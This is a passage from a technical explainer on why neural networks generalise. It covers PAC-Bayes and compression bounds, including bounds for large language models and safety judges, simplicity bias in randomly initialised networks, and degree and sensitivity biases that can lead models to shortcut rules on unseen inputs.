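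Spreading Q over many good rules lowers the divergence. Suppose 1,024 different programs of 1,000 bits each all add correctly. If Q is uniform over them, the divergence falls from 1,000 ln 2 to 990 ln 2, because it no longer includes the ten bits needed to pick out one program. This helps with neural networks, because many settings of the weights give almost the same answers.

The true error is still measured only on data from the same source as the training data. Suppose Q gives probability one half each to ordinary addition and the rival. The training error is zero and the divergence is 1,009 ln 2, so the bound is still 5.9%, but the learner gets half of all long sums wrong.

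Ebtekar and colleagues point out a more general limitation. The divergence does not change if we transform the prior and the posterior in the same reversible way. For example, we can add one to every rule's answers on long sums only. No answer to a short sum changes, and the training error, the true error and the divergence all stay the same. Ordinary addition becomes a rule that is wrong on every long sum, but it has the same guarantee. A prior that favours ordinary addition is therefore an assumption, and we cannot use the bound to check whether it is right.

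### What the bounds for language models cover

For a long time, generalisation bounds for large networks were vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this mainly to the networks' immense number of weights. One remedy, based on the Occam bound, is to count the bits in a compressed file of the trained weights. Wilson describes training the model, measuring its training error and the size of the compressed file, and putting both numbers into the formula.

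Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds for models that predict the next *token*, meaning a word or part of a word. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on web pages, but let training adjust only a much smaller set of numbers from which they could reconstruct all the weights. They could then guarantee that, on new documents from the same source as the training documents, the model's first guess is wrong on at most 96.41% of tokens. Random guessing would be right on only about one token in 50,000. Because of the compression, the model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its loss on new documents was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model. The bound for the ordinary model was vacuous.

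A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), counted each token as an example instead of each document. With far more examples, a model can have a much longer description before the bound becomes uninformative. The researchers stored each weight of published LLaMA 2 models in about two bits and measured the models' errors on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound on next-token error was 47.50% for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.26% for the one with 70 billion. The larger model predicts text better, but its bound is worse because its file is about ten times as big. By the square-root formula, 14 billion bits add about 6 percentage points to the bound and 140 billion bits add about 20.

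This guarantee is narrower than the one for documents, because it keeps the passages in the data fixed and covers only fresh draws of the token that follows each passage. For addition it would be empty, since every sum has one right answer and a fresh draw would only repeat it. Text is less predictable, so a model cannot do well on fresh tokens just by remembering the old ones. Lotfi and colleagues also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. The theorem doesn't guarantee this correlation, but it is useful evidence about those tasks.

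Later researchers kept a pretrained model fixed and counted only the bits that further training adds. This is valid if the pretrained model does not depend on the new examples, because it then counts as part of the description language. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a model with 4 billion weights, which they rewarded for answers that a program could check. They first trained a version with many adjustable numbers, then trained a version with very few to imitate it. The bound allows this because it depends only on the final rule, not on how the learner found it. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the final model's measured accuracy. It was also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy,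 so the training provably improved accuracy on new questions from the same source.

The most recent bounds are for safety judges, models that read a prompt and a response and decide whether the response is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted five existing judges to new safety labels. For a judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest adaptation takes 80 bits, made up of a two-bit number for each of 32 layers and a 16-bit scale. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, their most compact method bounded the error at between 16.9% and 22.6%, with 95% confidence. A standard method of adapting the same models had an actual error 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than the compact method's, but its bounds were vacuous because its adaptations took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The compact method gave useful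 bounds even with 792 examples.

Lamb and colleagues' guarantee can cover attempts to trick the judge, if the examples include such attempts as often as they occur in use. It no longer holds if someone changes the model that writes the responses, its settings or the mix of prompts. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee also holds only while new questions come from the same source as the training questions.

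For most practical purposes, a test on fresh examples works better than a bound. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out test data. If we hold back 10,000 short sums and a rule gets them all right, its error is at most ln(100)/10,000, or 0.046%, with 99% confidence, however long the rule is. Lamb and colleagues reply that labels can be too scarce to hold back, and that such tests don't reveal which properties of a model make it generalise. In their experiments, the length of the adaptation affected the bounds more than the size of the model did. But the rival rule would pass a test made up of short sums, so such a test has the same limitation as the bounds.

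### Carrying a bound over to long sums

A bound on short sums can tell us about other inputs if we assume something about how often those inputs occur in training. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the source of the training data, and q(x) its probability in later use. Suppose that no input is more than B times as frequent in later use, so q(x) ≤ B·p(x) for every x. Then, summing over the inputs that a rule gets wrong,

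error in later use = Σ q(x) ≤ B·Σ p(x) = B × true error.

The error can grow at most B-fold. Suppose one training example in ten is a long sum, and later use consists entirely of long sums, in the same relative proportions as in training. Then B = 10, and a bound of 0.70% becomes 7.0%. If only one example in a hundred is long, B = 100 and the bound becomes 70%. Bringing it back to 0.70% would take about ten million training examples. In both cases the rival rule would almost certainly get some training examples wrong, so a learner that must fit all the training data could not adopt it.

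If only one example in 100,000 is long, there is a 37% chance that a training set of 100,000 contains no long examples, and the rival may still fit the training data. B is then 100,000 and the bound is vacuous. If the source never produces long sums, p(x) is zero for all of them, so no finite B satisfies the condition and the bound gives no guarantee about the error on long sums.

The same problem can arise when the training data do include hard questions. The mathematics questions that Zhu and colleagues used range from high-school exercises to olympiad problems, and the bound applies to the average error across them. A model with an average error of 20% could fail every question in the hardest fifth.

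Suppose we instead assume that both the right answer and the learner's rule have the form ax + by + c, where x and y are the numbers to add. If the rule is right on 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, then a, b and c are all correct, and the rule gets every long sum right. But this assumption excludes the rival rule because it has a cutoff, and a large neural network can represent rules with a cutoff.

Labels for long sums would remove the need for either assumption. Zhu and colleagues show that if we test a rule on labelled examples from a new source, and the learner didn't use them to choose the rule, the error bound doesn't depend on the rule's description length. If the rule gets 1,000 random long sums right, its error on long sums is at most 0.46% with 99% confidence. The rival rule would get the first sum wrong. However, trainers lack such labels for hard instances.

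### How far a soft preference for simplicity goes

Wilson uses these bounds to explain a well-known result from 2016. Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers can fit completely random labels, even though the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. Older theories predict a network's error from the range of patterns it could fit, so they cannot explain the difference. Wilson attributes it to a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that networks can represent almost any rule but tend towards simple ones.

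In one of Wilson's examples, a polynomial of degree 15 has a penalty that grows with the power of x, so it uses high powers only when the data require them. On three test problems, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data. Soft preferences can also work better than built-in constraints. Trained vision transformers can treat shifted images more consistently than networks designed to do so, even though they have no built-in requirement to treat them the same way.

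This is a good explanation of success on short sums. If someone shuffled the 100,000 training answers, a flexible learner could still fit them, but it would need something like the million-bit table, and the bound would be vacuous. With the correct answers, a 1,000-bit rule fits and the bound is 0.70%. The learner can represent the same range of rules in both cases, and only the length of the rule it needs changes. Such bounds can be fairly tight. Wilson cites one that limits an image classifier's error to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

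Ebtekar and colleagues object that a soft preference guarantees good generalisation only if it suits the problem. A learner that can represent every rule can fit the data, but it may need a long rule. This objection is fair for any guarantee made before training, but it matters less afterwards, when we can measure the training error and the rule's length and see whether the bound is useful. Those measurements don't help with long sums, though, because the rival rule also has no training errors and a short description.

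The bounds also hold whatever preference the learner has. Wilson notes that the prior in the formula can differ from the learner's own, and that a poor match only loosens the bound. So we could use a prior that favours ordinary addition by a million to one and still correctly compute a bound of 0.71% for a network that had learned the rival. If the network's own bias favoured a cutoff at three digits over a method that works for any number of digits, it would tend to learn the rival whatever prior we put in the formula.

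## Which functions randomly initialised networks compute

Researchers can find out which rules a network's own bias favours by setting its weights at random, without training, and seeing which function it computes. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function, so some functions can come up far more often than others.

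Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured which functions a very small randomly initialised network computes. The network takes seven bits as input and outputs one bit. It has two hidden layers of 40 *ReLU* units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so the network's answers, listed in order, form a 128-bit string that describes its function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such strings, and the network can produce almost all of them.

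The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Many functions came up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat in ten billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. The r-th most common function had a frequency close to 1/(88.7r), or about 1.1% of draws for the most common one. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

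Ten billion draws are too few to measure frequencies below one in ten billion, so the measurements cover roughly eight orders of magnitude. The paper's figure of 39 orders of magnitude comes from extending the fitted curve to all 2¹²⁸ functions.

### The frequency-complexity bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a method based on *Lempel–Ziv* compression. The method cuts a string into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before, and counts them. The complexity of a 128-bit string is seven times the average of the word counts from reading it forwards and backwards. A function that copies its first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which makes three words, or 21 bits. The two constant functions count as 7 bits.

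All the frequent functions had low complexity. This fits a bound from an earlier paper on maps of many kinds:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is a Lempel–Ziv estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The constant a sets how quickly the upper limit on P(f) falls as complexity rises, and b sets the limit's overall height. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

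The bound holds because we can describe common outputs briefly. We first describe the map, then give its common outputs short code names and its rare ones long names. An output with probability P needs a name of about −log₂ P bits, so if the map is easy to describe, any output that random weights often produce has a short description. A network's map is easy to describe because it consists of filling in the weights and running the network on every input.

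A simple function can still be rare under the bound, which does not prove that a map favours any outputs. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) point out in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that random networks are unlikely to produce some functions with highly compressible tables of answers. They prove that a typical function from a very wide random ReLU network has another kind of simplicity, in that it gives the same answer even when many input bits change.

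The Lempel–Ziv measure comes from work on data compression and is defined without reference to the network, so this result is not true by definition. Measuring complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for a function gave similar results. The Lempel–Ziv figure depends on the order of the inputs, much as the length of "green" depends on the vocabulary, but the researchers found the effect negligible for orderings that are easy to describe.

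### From random weights to trained ones

Guess and check draws random weights until the network fits the training data. Its prior is P(f), the probability that a randomly initialised network computes the function f. Conditioning on the data rules out some functions but doesn't change the relative odds of the functions that fit.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used this prior in a PAC-Bayes bound on a network's error. For networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST handwritten digits, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the actual error was 32.0%. The bound applies to a learner that samples weights at random, but these networks learned by gradient descent, so using the bound here assumes that the two methods find similar functions.

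Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones in 10,000 MNIST images, stopping as soon as it classified them all correctly. They repeated this a million times from different random weights and recorded each network's answers on 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers.

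Guess and check would take far too long with 10,000 images, so the study used a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network with random weights. Gradient descent and random sampling found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96% under random sampling. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and the two methods usually gave each of these functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling.

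Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several other kinds of network and training method, and on data including clothing images and film reviews. Training details still mattered. In one set of runs, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 examples increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

Random sampling and gradient descent agreed much less when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found then accounted for 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under gradient descent. Gradient descent also had a higher average error (13.4% against 5.8%). Mingard and colleagues explain this by the volume of weight space that each function fills. If one function that fits the training data fills vastly more of the space than the others, gradient descent will probably reach it from most starting points.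 With noisy labels, no function dominates like this, so the path training takes matters more.

### Making the preference weaker

This agreement is a correlation, and something else about networks might explain why they generalise well. For a more direct test, Mingard and three colleagues changed the strength of the preference for simple functions and observed the effect on learning (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, *Nature Communications*, 2025).

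The researchers returned to functions of seven bits, this time with a ten-layer network of *tanh* units, which squash their summed inputs into the range from −1 to 1. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 weakened the network's preference for simple functions. With small weights, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, but the larger weights moved the network into what physicists call the *chaotic regime*, where small differences grow until nearly identical inputs give unrelated outputs. The same change has almost no effect in ReLU networks, largely because scaling up all the weights rescales the output without changing its sign.

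Each network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64, with 1,000 different starting points for each target function. The chaotic network made many more mistakes than the other network on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions consistent with the training data did no better than chance on any target.

The chaotic network is also biased towards simple functions. Its random weights produce the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. But this bias is too weak to outweigh the larger number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. The researchers found something close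 to this for the network with smaller weights. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of 120 bits would together be about a million times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

Even the better network often learned the wrong function, and the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target. This is partly because many functions fit the training data. With 64 training inputs, 635,376 functions fit the data but differ from the target on exactly four test inputs. If one of them is ten bits simpler than the target, random weights may produce it about a thousand times as often, and the network will usually learn it instead.

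The standard deviation of the starting weights can also affect how training proceeds, so varying it does not perfectly isolate the effect of the prior. However, the researchers predicted the complexity of the learned functions from the prior and the training data alone. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m random examples, which they calculated from the most accurate functions at that level. The predictions matched the main trends for both networks, which is good evidence that the prior largely explains the complexity of the learned functions in this small system. Larger starting weights also led to worse generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the researchers could not calculate the same predictions for systems that large.

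The paper suggests that these results may connect deep learning with Solomonoff induction, though Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for short programs explains that method's success.

### The volume hypothesis

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which is that of all the functions that fit the training data, training usually finds the one that fills the most weight space. If this is true, we could predict what a network will learn without following its training. The hypothesis explains why networks generalise only if most of the weight settings that fit the training data also give good answers on new inputs.

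Later tests seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein found that guess and check produced less accurate networks than gradient descent. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues instead estimated how much of the weight space gives each level of accuracy. In many cases, typical weights that fitted the data did at least as well as weights found by carefully tuned gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used far more, so they tested training sets of sizes in between.

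Each weight is +1 or −1, and the method takes a random walk through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at each step. Every time it visits a combination of training and test accuracy, it raises the penalty on that combination, and it continues until it visits all the combinations about equally often. The final penalty on each combination then shows how many weight settings produce it. Some runs took over 600 hours. The table shows test accuracy with gradient descent minus test accuracy with typical random weights that fit every training image, in percentage points. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes.

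| Data | Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

In every row the gap is much smaller with 600 images than with 30. It widens again only for the deeper network on MNIST, and this may be noise, because the accuracy of gradient descent there varied by four to six points between runs. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent and random sampling matched more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to 20,000. The volume hypothesis therefore seems to be a reasonable approximation when clean training data are plentiful and a poor one when they are scarce.

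Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from the network's bias towards simple functions rather than treat volume as the basic explanation, even where the hypothesis holds. We can define this bias without choosing a test, but whether a region of weight space "generalises well" depends on which new inputs we test, as well as on the network and training set.

### How the bias depends on architecture

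The preference for simple functions varies with the network's design. When Valle Pérez and colleagues added layers beyond the first two to their ReLU network, random weights produced simpler functions. Mingard and colleagues added *max-pooling*, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, to a network that classified clothes. This made the most accurate function they found more probable under both random sampling and gradient descent, and reduced the average error from 2.25% to 1.96%.

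*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) found that an architecture tends to produce functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often but not always low. This complexity depends especially on the *activation function*, the rule by which each unit turns its summed input into an output, and on the size of the weights in *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales the signals in a layer. The preference for simplicity therefore comes from common design choices, and other choices can weaken it.

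In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) applied these ideas to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They made the activation functions smoother in some versions and rescaled the LayerNorm weights in others. They measured simplicity as the ratio of a model's response to broad, gradual patterns in an image to its response to fine detail. In one version, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure based on overall sensitivity hardly changed.

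Chang and colleagues then trained the altered models further on several tasks. Models with a stronger preference for simplicity were more accurate on images that differed from the training data, including wildlife photographs from the iWildCam collection, while those with a weaker preference were better at resisting *adversarial attacks*, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool the model.

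### Why the most common function may not be the intended one

Most of the experiments above use test inputs from the same source as the training inputs. Functions of seven bits again show why this matters. Suppose an input is easy if its first bit is 0 and hard if its first bit is 1. The intended rule outputs the second bit on easy inputs and the third bit on hard ones, while the shortcut always outputs the second bit. Both rules fit all 64 easy inputs, but they disagree on 32 of the 64 hard ones.

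The Lempel–Ziv formula gives a complexity of 28 bits for the shortcut and 38.5 bits for the intended rule. If each extra bit halves a function's frequency, random weights produce the shortcut about 1,400 times as often as the intended rule. A network that trains only on easy inputs and follows this prior is therefore far more likely to learn the shortcut.

The usual experiment would not reveal this problem. If the training set were a random half of all 128 inputs, it would have about a one in a trillion chance of containing none of the 32 inputs on which the rules disagree. The data would rule out the shortcut, and the preference for simplicity would help the network find the intended rule among the remaining candidates.

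The same bias helps if we swap the two rules. If the trainers want the model to output the second bit in every case, and the rival rule switches to the third bit on hard inputs, the intended rule now fills more of the weight space. A preference for simplicity favours the intended rule over rivals that add an exception to it, but works against an intended rule with a condition that the easy examples never trigger.

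The large image experiments can't show how weight space divides between such rules. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on the training images and 100 test images. Two networks that agree on all of these might still disagree on every hard image. A function's large share of weight space may therefore include many rules that give different answers on hard images, in proportions that nobody measured.

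The experiments also start from random weights, whereas a pretrained model's weights already encode a great deal. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* acknowledges that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the initial bias. A rule that random weights almost never produce could be easy for a pretrained model to learn.

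*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to hard problems, because problems that have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A simple system that seems to solve one, even on held-out data, has most likely found a shortcut. The paper proposes using a low-capacity network as a detector. If the network does well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This is sensible for recognising objects in photographs, where we have good reason to think the intended rule is complicated. But in the seven-bit example, a small network could learn to copy the second bit whether that was the shortcut or the intended rule, so we could not tell from its success which it was.

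## Parity functions and inputs never seen in training

Suppose a network trains on the five four-bit strings that contain at most one 1. The label is 0 for 0000 and 1 for the other four. Several rules fit these labels. *Parity* gives 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. OR gives 1 if the string contains any 1s. The sum of the bits also fits. On strings with two 1s, such as 1100, parity gives 0, OR gives 1 and the sum gives 2.

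The *degree* of a rule is the largest number of different bits in any one term when we write the rule as a polynomial. The sum, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, has degree 1. OR is 1 − (1−x₁)(1−x₂)(1−x₃)(1−x₄), which has degree 4 because multiplying out the brackets produces the term x₁x₂x₃x₄. Parity also has degree 4.

The *sensitivity* of a rule is how many bits of a string change its output when flipped one at a time, averaged here over all 16 strings. Flipping any bit changes both the parity and the sum, so both have a sensitivity of 4. OR changes only between 0000 and the four strings with a single 1. Four flips from 0000 and one from each of those four strings change its output, so its sensitivity is 8/16, or 0.5.

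| Rule | Answer for 1100 | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| OR | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Parity | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A learner that prefers low degree would choose the sum, and one that prefers low sensitivity would choose OR. Neither would choose parity, which can easily be the intended rule. For example, if the task is to tell whether a list of whole numbers has an odd total, the intended rule is parity, because the total is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd numbers.

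### From frequency to degree

Interest in degree grew out of work on *spectral bias*, the tendency of networks to fit low frequencies first. We can write a curve as a sum of low-frequency and high-frequency waves. In 2019 Rahaman and colleagues found that ReLU networks learn the low-frequency waves first, so a network fitting a gentle trend with ripples on it learns the trend before the ripples.

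Bit strings have a similar decomposition. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the parity of a set of bits is simply their product. Any rule on strings is a weighted sum of such products, called its *Fourier–Walsh expansion*. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The number of bits in a product is analogous to frequency, because flipping any one of those bits changes the product's sign. A product of many bits is therefore sensitive to more of the input than a single bit is.

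The expansion also connects degree with sensitivity. For a rule that outputs +1 or −1, the average sensitivity is the sum of each product's squared weight times its number of bits. For the majority vote, this is ¼(1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5. Degree depends only on the longest product, however small its weight, so OR can have the maximum degree and a low average sensitivity.

### The lowest-degree rule that fits

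Suppose a network must judge whether a reviewer liked a film. Let x₁ be +1 if the wording is positive and −1 if it is negative, and let x₂ be +1 if the review is sincere and −1 if it is sarcastic. Sarcasm reverses the meaning, so the intended rule is x₁·x₂. If every training review is sincere, x₂ is always +1 and x₁·x₂ equals x₁. For any number a, the rule

(1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂

fits all the training data. The lowest-degree choice is a = 0, which judges by wording alone and gets every sarcastic review wrong. If x₂ instead recorded something irrelevant, such as the typeface, x₁ would be the intended rule and would be right on every review. The training data are the same in both cases.

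Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which rule networks learn when part of the input space is missing from training. They ranked the rules that fit the training data by how much squared weight each puts on the longest products of inputs, breaking ties by the next longest, and so on. Exactly one rule ranks lowest, and they found that several kinds of network learn it or something close to it.

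Their clearest proof is for *random features* models, in which the hidden units keep their random starting weights and training adjusts only the output weights, which set how much each unit contributes to the output. With d input bits, the average squared weight of a k-bit product in such a unit is proportional to 1/d^k. With 100 bits, this average is therefore roughly a hundred times smaller for two-bit products than for single bits, and the network needs much larger output weights to build x₁x₂ than to build x₁. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit, so it learns x₁. The proof assumes a very large number of units, long inputs, an intended rule that depends on only a few of the bits, and a suitable activation function. With ReLU units, the bias toward products of fewer bits is weaker. In one experiment, the model showed no bias toward a three-bit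 product over a four-bit product that fitted equally well.

Abbe and colleagues also prove versions of the result for two kinds of linear network with small starting weights. For *transformers*, the architecture behind most language models, the evidence is experimental. A transformer processes a string using *attention*, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The researchers trained transformers on 15-bit strings in which the first two bits were never both 1, with the parity of those two bits as the label. The models learned something very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. In ordinary 0 and 1 notation, this is the sum of the two bits, so when both bits were 1, the models output about 2, while the parity is 0.

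The preference for the lowest-degree rule has exceptions. Ordinary multi-layer networks, known as *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), often learned a mixture of that rule and the intended one, and large learning rates could strengthen the intended part. In some transformers, each position can use only earlier positions, and the model gets no other information about order. When these transformers learned a product of two bits with one bit fixed, *a* was at most 0.15 for six of the eight placements of the bits, but 0.55 and 0.47 for the other two. When *a* is near one half, the outputs on unseen strings are close to zero and match neither rule.

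The number of irrelevant bits also affects which rule a network learns. A transformer almost recovered the full product when the intended rule was the product of four bits, one of them fixed, and the string contained no other bits. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the lower-degree rule instead. We should therefore not expect every network to learn the sum in the opening example, where all four bits are relevant.

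*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the lowest-degree rule never uses an input that stayed fixed throughout training. If a rule that fits the training data uses such an input, replacing the input with its fixed value gives a rule that still fits and has shorter products. So a learner with this bias must fail whenever the intended rule depends on an input that never varied in the easy examples.

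Strings with few 1s cause a similar problem even though every bit varies. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the training strings contain at most r 1s, exactly one rule of degree r or less fits any given set of labels. So when the target is a parity of more than r bits, a lower-degree rule always fits the training labels too. In the opening example, that rule is the sum. They also trained an MLP on the parity of 15 bits, with a limit on the number of 1s that ranged from six to ten across runs. The lower the limit, the less weight the product of all 15 bits had in the function the network learned.

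### Why transformers favour low sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with *LSTMs*, an older architecture that reads a string one symbol at a time. With weights drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, random transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while random LSTMs did so much less often. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, but transformers had less. After training on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, both architectures fitted the training data perfectly, but the transformers still computed less sensitive functions.

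The researchers then tried two parity tasks on 40-bit strings, with 30,000 training examples each. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled. When only four bits counted, transformers generalised well, even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong, but LSTMs memorised the training data and stayed near chance on new strings. Parity over four bits has a sensitivity of 4 out of a possible 40, so these results match the bias towards low sensitivity, although Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that it may not be the direct cause. They also found no such difference in sensitivity when the models learned to classify film reviews.

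Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation based on attention for why transformers have difficulty with parity. If a position averages over n bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. A transformer can concentrate its attention on a few positions, which is enough for a rule that uses only a few bits, but parity depends on every bit. To compute the parity of a long string, the network has to amplify this tiny difference enough to change its answer.

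A transformer can compute parity by using LayerNorm, which divides a layer's signals by their standard deviation. If the signals are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero and the division magnifies small differences enormously. But a slight change to the weights usually makes the signals less equal, which removes most of the amplification. A small change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity can therefore make it compute a quite different function. Hahn and Rofin prove that in a wide network, with answers of +1 and −1, even a tiny random change to the weights eventually causes an average squared error of about 1 as strings get longer, which is as bad as answering 0 every time.

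This matters for training to the extent that gradient descent tends to settle where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The models filled in the remaining answers with a less sensitive function than the real one, especially when they had fewer examples. New transformers trained on the completed function were also less affected by small weight changes than ones trained on the real function. These results support the explanation, but the theorem covers only the limit of very long strings and does not describe how training proceeds.

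### The FIRST function

Average sensitivity cannot explain every limit on what transformers compute. The function FIRST outputs the first bit of a string and ignores the rest, so its average sensitivity is only 1. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that random transformers still almost never compute it on very long strings.

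They look at the sensitivity of each string instead of the average. A string has a sensitivity of zero if no single flip changes the answer. FIRST has no such strings, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer, and neither does parity. The majority function has exponentially many, since a single flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Kövér and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights, L layers and width D has, with probability 1, at least

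N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of zero sensitivity for every sufficiently large length N. Any function with fewer such strings occupies none of the volume of weight space in the limit, and they call it unlearnable. This is a real bias and not just a result of most functions having such strings. A function chosen uniformly at random has on average one string of zero sensitivity, and has none about 37% of the time.

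In practice, transformers do learn FIRST at moderate lengths. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds only for "sufficiently large" N, and that can mean very long strings. For a transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about N⁵⁹ strings. There are only 2^N strings of length N, so the bound cannot hold until N reaches about 535, and it may need far longer strings. The proof also omits the small constant that real networks add inside LayerNorm to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that when this constant is positive, a transformer with fixed weights can compute only functions that always give the same answer, if it must handle arbitrarily long strings with a fixed margin of confidence. That excludes even majority, which transformers learn reliably.

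So the proof is better evidence about which functions random weights tend to produce than about which ones training can reach. For parity, the experiments are consistent with the theory, since trained transformers failed to learn it even at the lengths tested.

### Errors in the inputs

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a network to the wrong rule when the training inputs contain errors. Suppose the right answer is 1 only if two bits are both 1, but each bit in the training data has a 30% chance of being wrong. When the network receives 11, there is only a 49% chance that both bits were really 1, so the best strategy is always to guess 0. On these inputs, always guessing 0 is right 75% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the intended rule. On clean inputs, the intended rule is always right, while always guessing 0 is wrong a quarter of the time.

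In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found this problem in larger examples. They trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on between five and eight bits, and flipped some input bits at random after computing the labels. The models came close to the best possible accuracy on new examples with bits flipped in the same way, but usually failed on examples without flipped bits. The failures were worse when the best rule for the inputs with flipped bits was much less sensitive than the intended rule.

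Peters and colleagues separated the effect of sensitivity from that of accuracy by building a case in which the two rules were almost equally accurate on damaged inputs but differed greatly in sensitivity. Transformers learned the less sensitive one. A penalty for low sensitivity allowed them to learn the intended rule, but only at roughly the right strength. The penalty didn't help when the simpler rule was much more accurate on the damaged inputs.

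Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits avoid this problem because each is the best rule for damaged inputs as well as clean ones. Transformers learned both kinds of rule from damaged inputs when the rule depended on only a few of the bits, but those results are weak evidence about other functions. The effect also requires fairly high error rates, which Peters and colleagues note may not occur in natural data.

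### How data size and repetition affect parity

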